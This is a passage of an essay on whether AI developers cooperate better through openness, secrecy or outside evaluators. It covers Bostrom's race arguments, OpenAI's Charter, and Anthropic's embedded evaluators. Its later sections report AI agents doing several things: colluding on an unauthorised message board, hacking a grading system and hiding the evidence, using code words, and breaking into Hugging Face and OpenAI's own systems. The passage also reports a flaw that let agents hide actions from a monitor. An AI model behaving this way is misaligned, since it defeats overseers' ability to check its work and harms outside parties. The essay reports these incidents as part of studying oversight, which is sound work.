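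But the model leaves out computing power. Openness can give a small group the ideas it needs to compete, but the group still has to get the hardware elsewhere. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, success will depend more on who has the most computers, so control over AI will more closely follow existing wealth and political power. Open projects already face this constraint. The German-led OpenGPT-X project used 800,000 hours of taxpayer-funded processor time to train one fairly small model.

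### Making it less costly to lose

Bostrom's most direct argument that openness helps developers cooperate is that it could lead them to expect a share in the benefits of advanced AI even if a rival builds it first. If developers are open now, openness may become hard to abandon, because it becomes a norm or because they make commitments they can't easily escape. Developers who expect to share in the benefits would have less reason to put speed before safety and would find it easier to cooperate.

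The game in the previous section can illustrate the argument. Suppose that two companies have equal chances of winning if they are equally careful, but a company that cuts its safety work alone wins with probability 0.6. Cutting safety also costs a company 5 in expected accidents. In one case, the winner keeps most of the benefits, so that winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 20. In the other, the winner shares more, so that winning is worth 70 and losing is worth 50. Each company's expected payoffs are:

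| | Winner keeps most | Winner shares more |
|---|---|---|
| **Both are careful (a)** | 60 | 60 |
| **Only this company is careful (b)** | 52 | 58 |
| **Only the rival is careful (c)** | 63 | 57 |
| **Neither is careful (d)** | 55 | 55 |

When the winner keeps most of the benefits, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by cutting safety whatever the other does. If the winner shares more, being careful becomes the better choice for each company, again regardless of what the other does. The total prize is the same in both cases, so the change comes entirely from the smaller gap between winning and losing.

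A developer that loses the race could share in the benefits without receiving the winner's research. Bostrom himself suggests that developers could own shares in one another, form joint ventures or pledge to collaborate. Publishing research may not be the most reliable way to share the benefits.

He also raises an objection to relying on openness for this purpose. If dangerous AI is still far off, a developer might publish freely now and stop later, gaining the immediate benefits of openness without tightening the race when caution matters most. But a developer that keeps the option of closing has not credibly committed to sharing anything. Releasing a model is irreversible, but the developer can still withhold its next one, and rivals in a race care most about the models at the end of it.

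### OpenAI and Meta

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, openness was part of its identity. It later kept its leading models closed. Linåker and colleagues report that several open projects, including EleutherAI and the BigScience Workshop, started as attempts to recreate GPT-2 and GPT-3. In August 2025, after long opposing the open release of its leading models, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss. OpenAI may have had good reasons for each change, but a competitor that slowed down in 2016 because it expected OpenAI to share its later work would have been disappointed.

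Meta has changed course more quickly. It released four generations of its Llama models with open weights, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, justified this by saying that Llama would improve as more people used it. In April 2026 Meta moved on to Muse Spark, whose weights it did not release, and in August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights. Because Zuckerberg had justified openness by its benefits to Meta, competitors had little reason to treat it as a promise.

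Both histories support Bostrom's objection, but they don't show that openness was useless while it lasted. A Meta developer told Linåker and colleagues that people had downloaded Llama models and their derivatives 650 million times and had uploaded about 60,000 modified versions. People can keep using the copies they have whatever Meta does next, so the releases gave the public something of lasting value, even though they gave rivals little assurance about the future.

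Some institutions have firmer reasons to stay open. The National Library of Norway releases all the AI work it legally can, because the government paid for it. But the commitment argument is about developers competing to build the most powerful AI, and the library is not one of them.

### What open projects share and what they keep back

The study by Linåker and colleagues helps show what this view means in practice. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had released language models. To choose projects, they started from the 250 most downloaded models that met their criteria on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, then added community-run projects, which the list had missed. The projects ranged from Meta's Llama to Masakhane, a grassroots initiative for African languages. At least two researchers checked the analysis of each interview, and the team sent the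 findings to the interviewees to verify.

Most of the collaboration happened after a model's release, when anyone could adapt the model, test it or report problems. A Chinese research institute, BAAI, released a dataset for refining models, and within three months outsiders had used it on more than 130 models. Before release, small teams ran most projects and chose their partners. AI Singapore, which develops models for Southeast Asian languages, communicated privately with Meta's Llama team and built one model jointly with Google.

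The BigScience Workshop was more open from the start. More than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations helped develop its model, BLOOM, but the company Hugging Face coordinated the work and kept the final say. A developer from EleutherAI thought that running the project by committee was slow and produced compromises more often than agreement.

Even in this part of the industry, developers withhold a lot. The developer from Ai2 said that organisations treat their training methods as "a very closely guarded secret". Informal conversations about these methods are fairly easy to arrange, but formal collaborations are much harder. Companies also hold back datasets they have carefully prepared and software that works only with their internal systems. A developer at Ant Group complained that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released only the weights of its R1 model, without the data or training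 software needed to reproduce it.

Like engineers at steel minimills, many AI developers seem to share useful information but withhold what is vital. It is hard to know how general this pattern is, because the study covered mostly successful and well-known projects. Developers may also have exaggerated how much they share, in which case they withhold even more than they said.

### Whether a release is an act of cooperation

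Paris and colleagues investigated whether openness includes collaboration by definition. They sorted the abstracts of 224,123 articles from many disciplines by topic, picked out 98 concepts of openness, and studied how scholars define them. In some fields, participation is part of what openness means. "Open strategy", for example, involves outsiders in decisions that an organisation's own members usually make. But writers on AI often present collaboration as a benefit of openness rather than part of its definition. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI mentions collaborative improvement as a benefit but doesn't require anyone to build or maintain a system together. Paris and colleagues add that large companies often develop the most popular models on Hugging Face with little outside help.

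The main objection to equating openness with cooperation is that a company can build a model alone, release it and ignore whatever anyone does with it. The company may not be giving anything up, either. *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) argues that firms which innovate for their own use can benefit from revealing their innovations to rivals. If a company benefits from releasing a model regardless of what others do, there is no collective action problem for the release to solve, however much the public gains from it.

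Companies can also release models to compete. If a company gives away a model similar to one that its rival sells, it can take the rival's customers and attract developers to its own products. Linåker and colleagues cite a leaked memo in which Google developers advised the company to "own" the ecosystem around open models and benefit from others' work. Meta's licence for Llama required some large users to obtain special permission, and the developer at Ant Group could not apply for access because he was in mainland China. These are sensible ways to compete, but they don't aim for a result that all the developers prefer.

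Defenders of the view can reply that reciprocity arises across a community over many years, so looking at one release at a time misses it. Some evidence supports this. EleutherAI volunteers and Hugging Face staff jointly wrote a version of the code for running Meta's first Llama model, drawing on code EleutherAI had written for its own models. People who worked on BigScience later took its code and techniques to companies such as Mistral and Cohere. After DeepSeek released R1, teams at Hugging Face and Ant Group set out to reproduce its abilities, and Ant Group's team wanted to share openly how to do so. The community as a whole could benefit without any of these developers having to repay a particular person.

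The reply is convincing about communities whose members keep contributing, but less convincing about how rival companies come to trust one another. A minimill engineer could refuse to help a firm that had never helped him, but a developer that publishes to everyone can't exclude those who give nothing back. Many open AI projects also last only a month or two, according to the Ant Group developer, so participants have little time to build up obligations. And if the largest companies contribute only when it suits them, the smaller developers who depend on their models can't retaliate in a comparable way.

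Some open-source licences make reciprocity compulsory. Under these "copyleft" licences, anyone who distributes a program that reuses the code must give others the same rights to it. This comes closer to cooperation, because each contributor knows that competitors who distribute improved versions must share them too. But OpenAI released gpt-oss under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a competitor can improve the models and keep the improvements to itself.

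## The view that cooperative developers must keep some research secret

A developer that wants to cooperate may have reason to publish less. Bostrom, who also made several of the arguments for openness, thinks that if developers share their algorithms and code, the race to build advanced AI will probably be closer in its final stages. Developers in a close race have little time to be careful. On this view, a cooperative developer shares its safety methods but withholds research that would help others build more powerful systems.

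### How openness tightens a race

If developers all publish their algorithms and code, the main remaining differences between them are computing power and training data. Bostrom therefore expects more developers to be near the state of the art when research is open. He is less concerned that openness would speed up the whole field, because he expects that effect to be modest.

A developer with a small lead cannot pause without losing it. This matters most if some safety work depends on the details of the finished system and so has to come last. Bostrom imagines safety work that takes six months after the AI is otherwise fully functional. A developer nine months ahead of its nearest rival could do this work and still finish three months ahead. If publishing its methods had cut its lead to two months, the rival would have a working system while the developer still had four months of safety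 work to do. A careless rival could launch at once, and the developer might lose its influence over what happened next.

Safety may also reduce performance. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept this slowdown for a while and use the time to find a safe design without it, or to reach a global agreement that stops others from launching faster but more dangerous systems. A developer with close rivals would lose its lead as soon as it accepted the slowdown.

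Openness also increases the number of developers who have to agree. If each of n capable developers would go ahead without adequate safeguards with probability q, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 0.1, this is 19% for two developers, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Real developers influence one another, and a law could lower q for all of them. But Bostrom expects coordination to get harder as the number of competitors grows.

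Bostrom doubts that many AI systems of similar power would keep one another in check, partly because developers who use the same published code may all build systems with the same flaw. Having several systems also doesn't guarantee that any of them will act in people's interests.

The argument assumes that publishing algorithms helps competitors catch up and that hiding them preserves the leader's advantage. Both assumptions are open to question, because publishing or hiding algorithms has less effect if computing power decides who leads. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit in 2026 that access to computing power would increasingly determine which companies gain an advantage, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

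The argument also assumes that important safety work cannot start until a system is nearly finished. If developers could do it all in advance, they would have less need to pause. Recent practice gives Bostrom some support. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the industry needed new tools to make development itself safe, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Earlier safety policies had focused on finished models.

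How much a tighter race matters also depends on whose interests one counts. Bostrom mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy humanity's future. He finds a close race easier to defend if one gives priority to people alive today, because it makes it more likely that many people will share in the benefits of AI. Openness may also bring those benefits sooner.

### What makes secrecy cooperative

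Companies often profit from keeping research secret, so secrecy is not cooperative in itself. A secretive developer cooperates if it uses its lead to test for longer or to accept a slower system, instead of racing as hard as it can to win by more.

Bostrom's case for secrecy covers algorithms, scientific insights and code, and it applies mainly when advanced AI is near. Research that a developer publishes long before then would probably have spread anyway. But he adds that if it is easier to move from secrecy to openness than the other way around, a developer that starts out open may lose a valuable option. He considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much of other kinds of research. He also generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance, which may reassure rivals that they would gain something if that developer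 won.

### OpenAI's Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected to become more secretive, and it also made an unusually strong promise to cooperate. It was trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

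The promise addresses the problem Bostrom describes. If a careful developer is two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of the next competitor, its margin grows from two months to eight when OpenAI drops out, which is enough for six months of safety work. OpenAI's staff could also help with that work. None of this requires OpenAI to publish anything, and if OpenAI gave the same technical help to everyone, the leader could lose its margin again.

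Under the heading "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in the future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. OpenAI evidently thought it could cooperate more while publishing less.

But the wording left OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI did not name anyone else to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious or how likely it was to succeed, or explain what it would do if two such projects were equally close. It also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have enough influence, so in effect it committed to keep competing until it had a good enough reason to stop.

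Microsoft may have gained the power to block the promise about a year later. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reported that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made this clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, and discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger under it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes Amodei's reaction: "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". This account is partly the recollection of someone who now runs a rival company, and OpenAI might still have been able to assist a competitor without merging. OpenAI still cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as part of its effort to align its incentives with a good outcome.

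By 2026 it was unclear whether OpenAI still stood by the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out new principles for the company that did not include the promise. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, but he did not promise to stop competing with anyone. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

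Yet OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, says the company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to adopt the Charter. The critics asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and describe how it had prepared to carry it out.

OpenAI's latest proposals would instead let companies keep competing within common limits, much as Askell and colleagues had proposed, without any of them having to step aside. In their November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards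 before passing each capability threshold.

OpenAI's prediction that it would publish less came true. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety, whereas the Charter had given only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. OpenAI has since released some open-weight models, and it has described some of its safety methods. Altman wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs it expects to make its models substantially more capable. He hoped other companies would build on this approach.

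According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI also plans to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although competitors could learn from it. This is openness about capabilities, which Bostrom views less favourably than openness about safety techniques. He cites a simple model in which developers who know more about one another's capabilities race harder, even if they learn nothing about how to build a better system.

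### Sharing only with careful developers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, puts more weight on who receives the information. In *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022), he compares AI developers to people racing through a minefield, where anyone who steps on a mine may harm everyone. He advises careful developers to share information with one another but not with careless ones, who could use it to catch up.

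Even if every developer in the group is careful, one that shares its capability research gives up some of its lead over the others, so it has to rely on them to pause when it does. The group must also decide whom to admit. If it wrongly excludes a careful developer, the two sides may duplicate some work, but the group can admit that developer later. It cannot take back information it has already shared with a careless one.

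Even a well-chosen group may not keep its secrets. Employees change jobs and take ideas with them, and outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Leading developers have begun working together to prevent this copying. Krakovna adds that it is hard to verify how much technical information a company shares, or to enforce either openness or secrecy. She suggests that leading companies jointly draw up guidelines for what to share, and considers it safer to share papers and data than code, because the code is hard to reconstruct from them.

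### GPT-2 and Google DeepMind

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fluent English. It released a small version but withheld the full one because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Before the full release, it gave selected partners early access. For example, researchers at Cornell University studied whether people found the model's text credible, and a team at the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect it.

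The staged release gave researchers some time to study the model, but in August two young computer scientists released their own version of the full model. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Altman now calls the original worry "misplaced", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to release its systems gradually so that society can adapt.

OpenAI was worried about malicious users rather than a tighter race, so the episode does not directly test Bostrom's argument. It does show that a developer can misjudge which work is dangerous, though being too cautious delayed the full release by only nine months.

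Google DeepMind's later delays had a more commercial motive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that the company had made it harder for staff to publish. It imposed a six-month delay on generative AI papers that it considered strategically important. Former researchers said it was most reluctant to publish findings that competitors could exploit, or that made its Gemini models look bad.

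A six-month delay may preserve part of a lead, but DeepMind could use that lead either to improve safety or to move further ahead. Bostrom's argument gives little support for withholding unflattering comparisons. If a comparison shows that a company's model is less safe than its rivals', publishing it warns the public without doing much to help competitors build a stronger model.

### Whether others can trust a secretive developer

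Companies can use secrecy to hide careless work, and it may also prevent outsiders from catching honest mistakes. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May 2026 that supposedly separate AI agents were exchanging messages, but the company did not understand the significance. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". In July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Outsiders who might have recognised the danger sooner did not know about it, though these details do not show that OpenAI was trying to conceal the problem.

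Defenders of secrecy can reply that OpenAI could have reported the agents' behaviour without revealing how to build its models. This is a good reply, because information about incidents can often be separated from information about algorithms. But the company usually makes that separation itself, and it has an interest in treating embarrassing facts as trade secrets. Bostrom suggests that a trusted neutral party could monitor progress at competing organisations. A company's secrecy about research is much less worrying if someone independent can also check what else it is withholding.

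Bostrom's argument is also convenient for a company that considers itself the careful one. When an interviewer at the DealBook Summit asked Altman about Anthropic's safety practices, he replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing". If neither company can assess the other, neither has a strong basis for believing that it should lead. OpenAI would also struggle to keep its Charter promise to assist a safety-conscious project, because it would first have to recognise one.

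Bostrom's argument requires only that a leader be more careful when it has time to spare, not that it be more careful than its rivals. Even a moderately careful company might complete six months of safety work if it could do so without losing the lead. But secrecy protects whoever is ahead, so if the least careful developer leads, its secrecy makes it harder for more careful ones to overtake it. A promise to assist a safer rival would be some evidence that a secretive company was sincere, but only if the company could not easily get out of it.

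A developer with a lead might not use it to work on safety. Askell and colleagues offer some reassurance, arguing that a long lead weakens the incentive to trade safety for speed. But they also note that a company far ahead of its competitors might use its position to undermine them. A long lead can therefore make an accident less likely while increasing the danger that one company gains too much power.

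A lead weakens a developer's incentive to hurry, and Anthropic has also committed to delay in some circumstances if it has a significant lead. This commitment makes the company easier to hold to account, although Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant. Developers have also slowed down without a long lead. OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. So a lead is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint, but it makes restraint easier.

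Rivals may also interpret secrecy as hostility. In the same interview, Altman called the "race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing. A developer that cannot see how much progress its rivals have made may assume they are ahead and hurry. Bostrom proposes building trust by being open about goals and giving competitors a stake in one another's success.

Publishing can also seem hostile. The *Financial Times* also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT, partly because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked such papers, and said that its researchers give the affected company a chance to fix any flaws before they publish. Under that practice, the flaws stay secret while the competitor has a chance to make its product safer.

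## The view that openness is owed to outside evaluators, not to rivals

On this view, cooperation between AI developers needs assurance, meaning evidence that lets one party check that another is keeping its promises. A developer can provide this evidence without showing its work to competitors, as long as an independent evaluator sees the work and reports whether the promises were kept. Developers therefore owe openness to outside evaluators, and their rivals need only the evaluators' verdict.

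People who hold this view accept much of the case for secrecy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. So Anthropic lets evaluators see much of it and has them share their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

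### Claims that outsiders can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) sets out ways for developers to provide this kind of evidence. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who had published their paper on cooperation the year before, were all among its many co-authors. Companies had widely adopted ethical principles for AI, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the companies were following them. Brundage and colleagues point out that air passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions that make flying safe, rather than the company's publicity about safety.

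"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. The evidence doesn't have to amount to proof. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be verifiable, but "we tested this model for a month before releasing it" qualifies. One question the paper aims to help answer is how a developer could verify that its competitors will follow best practices rather than cut corners.

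They make ten recommendations, which they group under institutions, software and hardware. The mechanisms they recommend would reveal very different amounts of technical detail:

| Mechanism | How it helps people check claims | Technical detail revealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Third-party audits** | Independent auditors assess what a developer says | Potentially a lot, but only to the auditors |
| **Red teaming** | People attack a system to find its weaknesses | Little about how the system works |
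| **Bias and safety bounties** | Developers reward outsiders who report flaws | Little |
| **Incident sharing** | Developers tell others when their systems misbehave | Some, if they explain the cause |
| **Audit trails** | Developers record how they built and used a system | A lot, to whoever reads the records |
| **Interpretability** | Researchers study what happens inside a model | A lot, because they usually need the weights |
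| **Privacy-preserving machine learning** | Developers can back up their promises to protect personal data | Little |
| **Secure hardware** | Chips protect data and can provide evidence of what they ran | Little |
| **Precise measurement of computing power** | A developer reports how much computing a project used | The scale of the project, which rivals would like to know |
| **Computing power for academics** | Academics can test claims that require large computers | Nothing the developer has not already released |

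Audits, audit trails and interpretability reveal the most, and they are among the best ways to check how a developer built a system. But a developer can choose who sees the results, so it can undergo a thorough check without telling its rivals much.

Brundage and colleagues warn that people can't verify every important claim, and that verification alone would not make developers responsible. Governments and standards organisations would also need to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

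### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made outside evaluation the basis of a plan to slow the industry down. His reasons for slowing down were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Under his plan, companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

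The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for this, partly because of competition law. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, although compliance would be harder to verify. Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in this order.

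The evaluators would check whether a company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts". He considers them essential for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes station inside banks.

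Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to require other leading developers to do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed the evaluators were a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them too.

A company risks less by admitting evaluators than by pausing alone, because it can keep developing AI at full speed while they watch. This makes it easier for one company to go first. But it also means that a company with evaluators in its offices isn't necessarily cooperating, because it may not be exercising any restraint for them to reveal.

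### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done so far

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

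On 15 October Anthropic said it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models' neural networks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

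Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which is reviewing the parts of Anthropic's August risk report that cover chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

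OpenAI tried a smaller version before Altman made his pledge. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers examined internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises.

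In a pilot, METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the system OpenAI used to monitor them. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. The pilot shows that, even during a short visit, outsiders can find security problems that a company's own staff have missed or not yet dealt with.

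In mid-October, OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for embedding evaluators more permanently, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the White House accord, which included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November, including embedded evaluators among five principles for a possible law.

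### Why developers may resist inspection

States could save the cost of an arms race by negotiating limits on their weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main reason is that monitoring which reveals enough of a state's weapons programme to assure others that it is complying may also reveal enough to threaten its security. For example, a government that opens its military bases to prove that it has no banned missiles also shows a potential attacker where to find its permitted ones.

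Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in the dispute over Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, great-power competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

An agreement is possible only if the inspected party is willing to show inspectors at least as much as they need to see to detect cheating. Two sides may therefore fail to reach an agreement even if both want one and intend to comply with it.

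Information that AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, which cites a person familiar with the negotiations between developers and evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds information about architecture, for example, because it fears leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural information, after an internal review, when there is a strong enough reason.

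Companies have an advantage over states because an outside evaluator does not compete with the company it inspects. The inspectors a state admits may report everything they see to a military rival, whereas what METR sees at Anthropic harms Anthropic commercially only if it leaks. The stakes are also lower, since losing a trade secret usually means losing money, which is less serious than losing a war. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who contributed to the 2020 report, thinks the companies exaggerate the difficulty. She told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

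### Ways to check without exposing secrets

Developers can raise y by controlling what happens to the information that inspectors see. "Structured transparency" refers to arrangements that let people use information for an agreed purpose and no other. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) breaks it into five parts. Input privacy lets someone do a calculation with information they can't see. Output privacy stops them from working backwards from the result to the information. Input verification shows that the information is genuine, and output verification shows that the calculation was correct. Flow governance ensures that nobody can change these rules without the others' agreement.

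METR uses ordinary office rules to limit who can see sensitive information. METR (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. According to Clubic, METR's embedded team at Anthropic has signed binding agreements, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. These rules make leaks less likely, but Anthropic still has to trust the six people who have access.

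Technical methods could reduce x, the amount that any person has to see. Many of them rely on the fact that training the most powerful models takes large numbers of specialised chips. Suppose two developers agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations until they have better safeguards. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposes a way to enforce such rules by monitoring chips. A simplified version would work as follows.

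Each developer first declares its chips to an inspector, who compares the declaration with the manufacturers' sales records. Suppose that a developer has 10,000 chips, that each can do 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and that the developer uses 40% of this capacity. It can then do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸

calculations per second, and would take about 289 days to reach the limit. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days. So the inspector can tell from the number of chips alone who is able to break the agreement and how soon.

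During training, the chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights and compute a short digital fingerprint of it. Any change to the copy would change the fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly work out the weights from the fingerprint. The developer keeps the copies and gives the inspector the fingerprints, so it can't later substitute a different model without the inspector noticing.

The developer then declares how it carried out each training run, and the inspector picks some stretches of training at random. A secure computer on the developer's premises repeats each stretch, starting from one saved copy, and reports whether the result closely matches the next. If a fraction f of the stretches are false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

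1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 5% are false and the inspector checks 50, the chance of finding at least one false one is about 92%. The inspector then tells the other developer whether the inspected developer has kept to the limit.

| | What they learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| **The inspector** | How many chips the developer has, how much computing each run used, and whether its declarations are accurate | The weights and the training data |
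| **The rival developer** | Whether the developer kept to the limit | How close it came, or how it trains its models |
| **The public** | Whatever the two developers let the inspector publish | Everything else |

A cryptographic proof could replace the secure computer. With a "zero-knowledge" proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer would prove that the weights behind a fingerprint came from a training run below the limit, and its rival could check the proof directly. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models, but each takes far more computing than the original calculation, which is a serious problem for the world's largest training runs. A proof also covers only the training runs that a developer declares, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips.

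So far, developers have mainly tried the office rules. Secure hardware already exists for other purposes, and in 2020 Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers use it for machine learning and that at least one company measure very precisely the computing power used in a single project. Shavit's scheme is a proposal, and competing AI companies are not known to have used anything like it to enforce an agreement.

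Even if all of these methods worked, they would suit some promises better than others. A computer can check whether a training run stayed below a limit, but deciding whether a company tested its model carefully enough takes some judgement. Someone has to read documents, question staff and examine what the model did.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first invited them to its offices for two days from 29 July, then asked them back twice to address unanswered questions. They spent six days there in total and could study the agents' logs only on the premises. OpenAI shared more than 1,000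 very long transcripts.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that some 700 joined the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's researchers had accidentally given the agents impossible tasks. The agents found a way to pass by hacking, but came to believe, wrongly, that the grading system would fail them for cheating. They shared tips on how to spy on the grading system and hide the evidence of what they had done.

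OpenAI restricted the investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been hacking other systems over two months. In that time they also broke into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and exposed some of its internal data. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said this was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for understanding how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth.

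The investigators also had too little time. They learned only on their last day how the agents had organised themselves, so a shorter visit would have given them a significantly worse understanding of the attack. Because they couldn't read everything, they used AI models to analyse the transcripts. Wijk said that these models, which were similar to those under investigation, were "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' reasoning. The agents' use of code words also made the analysis harder.

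The logs were also not enough to fully explain why the agents behaved as they did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. An investigator who can run a model can change its instructions and see whether it misbehaves again, which isn't possible with logs alone.

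The investigation was still useful to OpenAI's competitors. Amodei cited METR's findings in September when he argued that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. So a rival learned enough, without access to OpenAI's models or code, to reconsider its own plans. But the investigators were trying to explain a disaster that OpenAI had already admitted. It would be harder to check whether a company was secretly breaking a promise, because the company would have a reason to hide the evidence.

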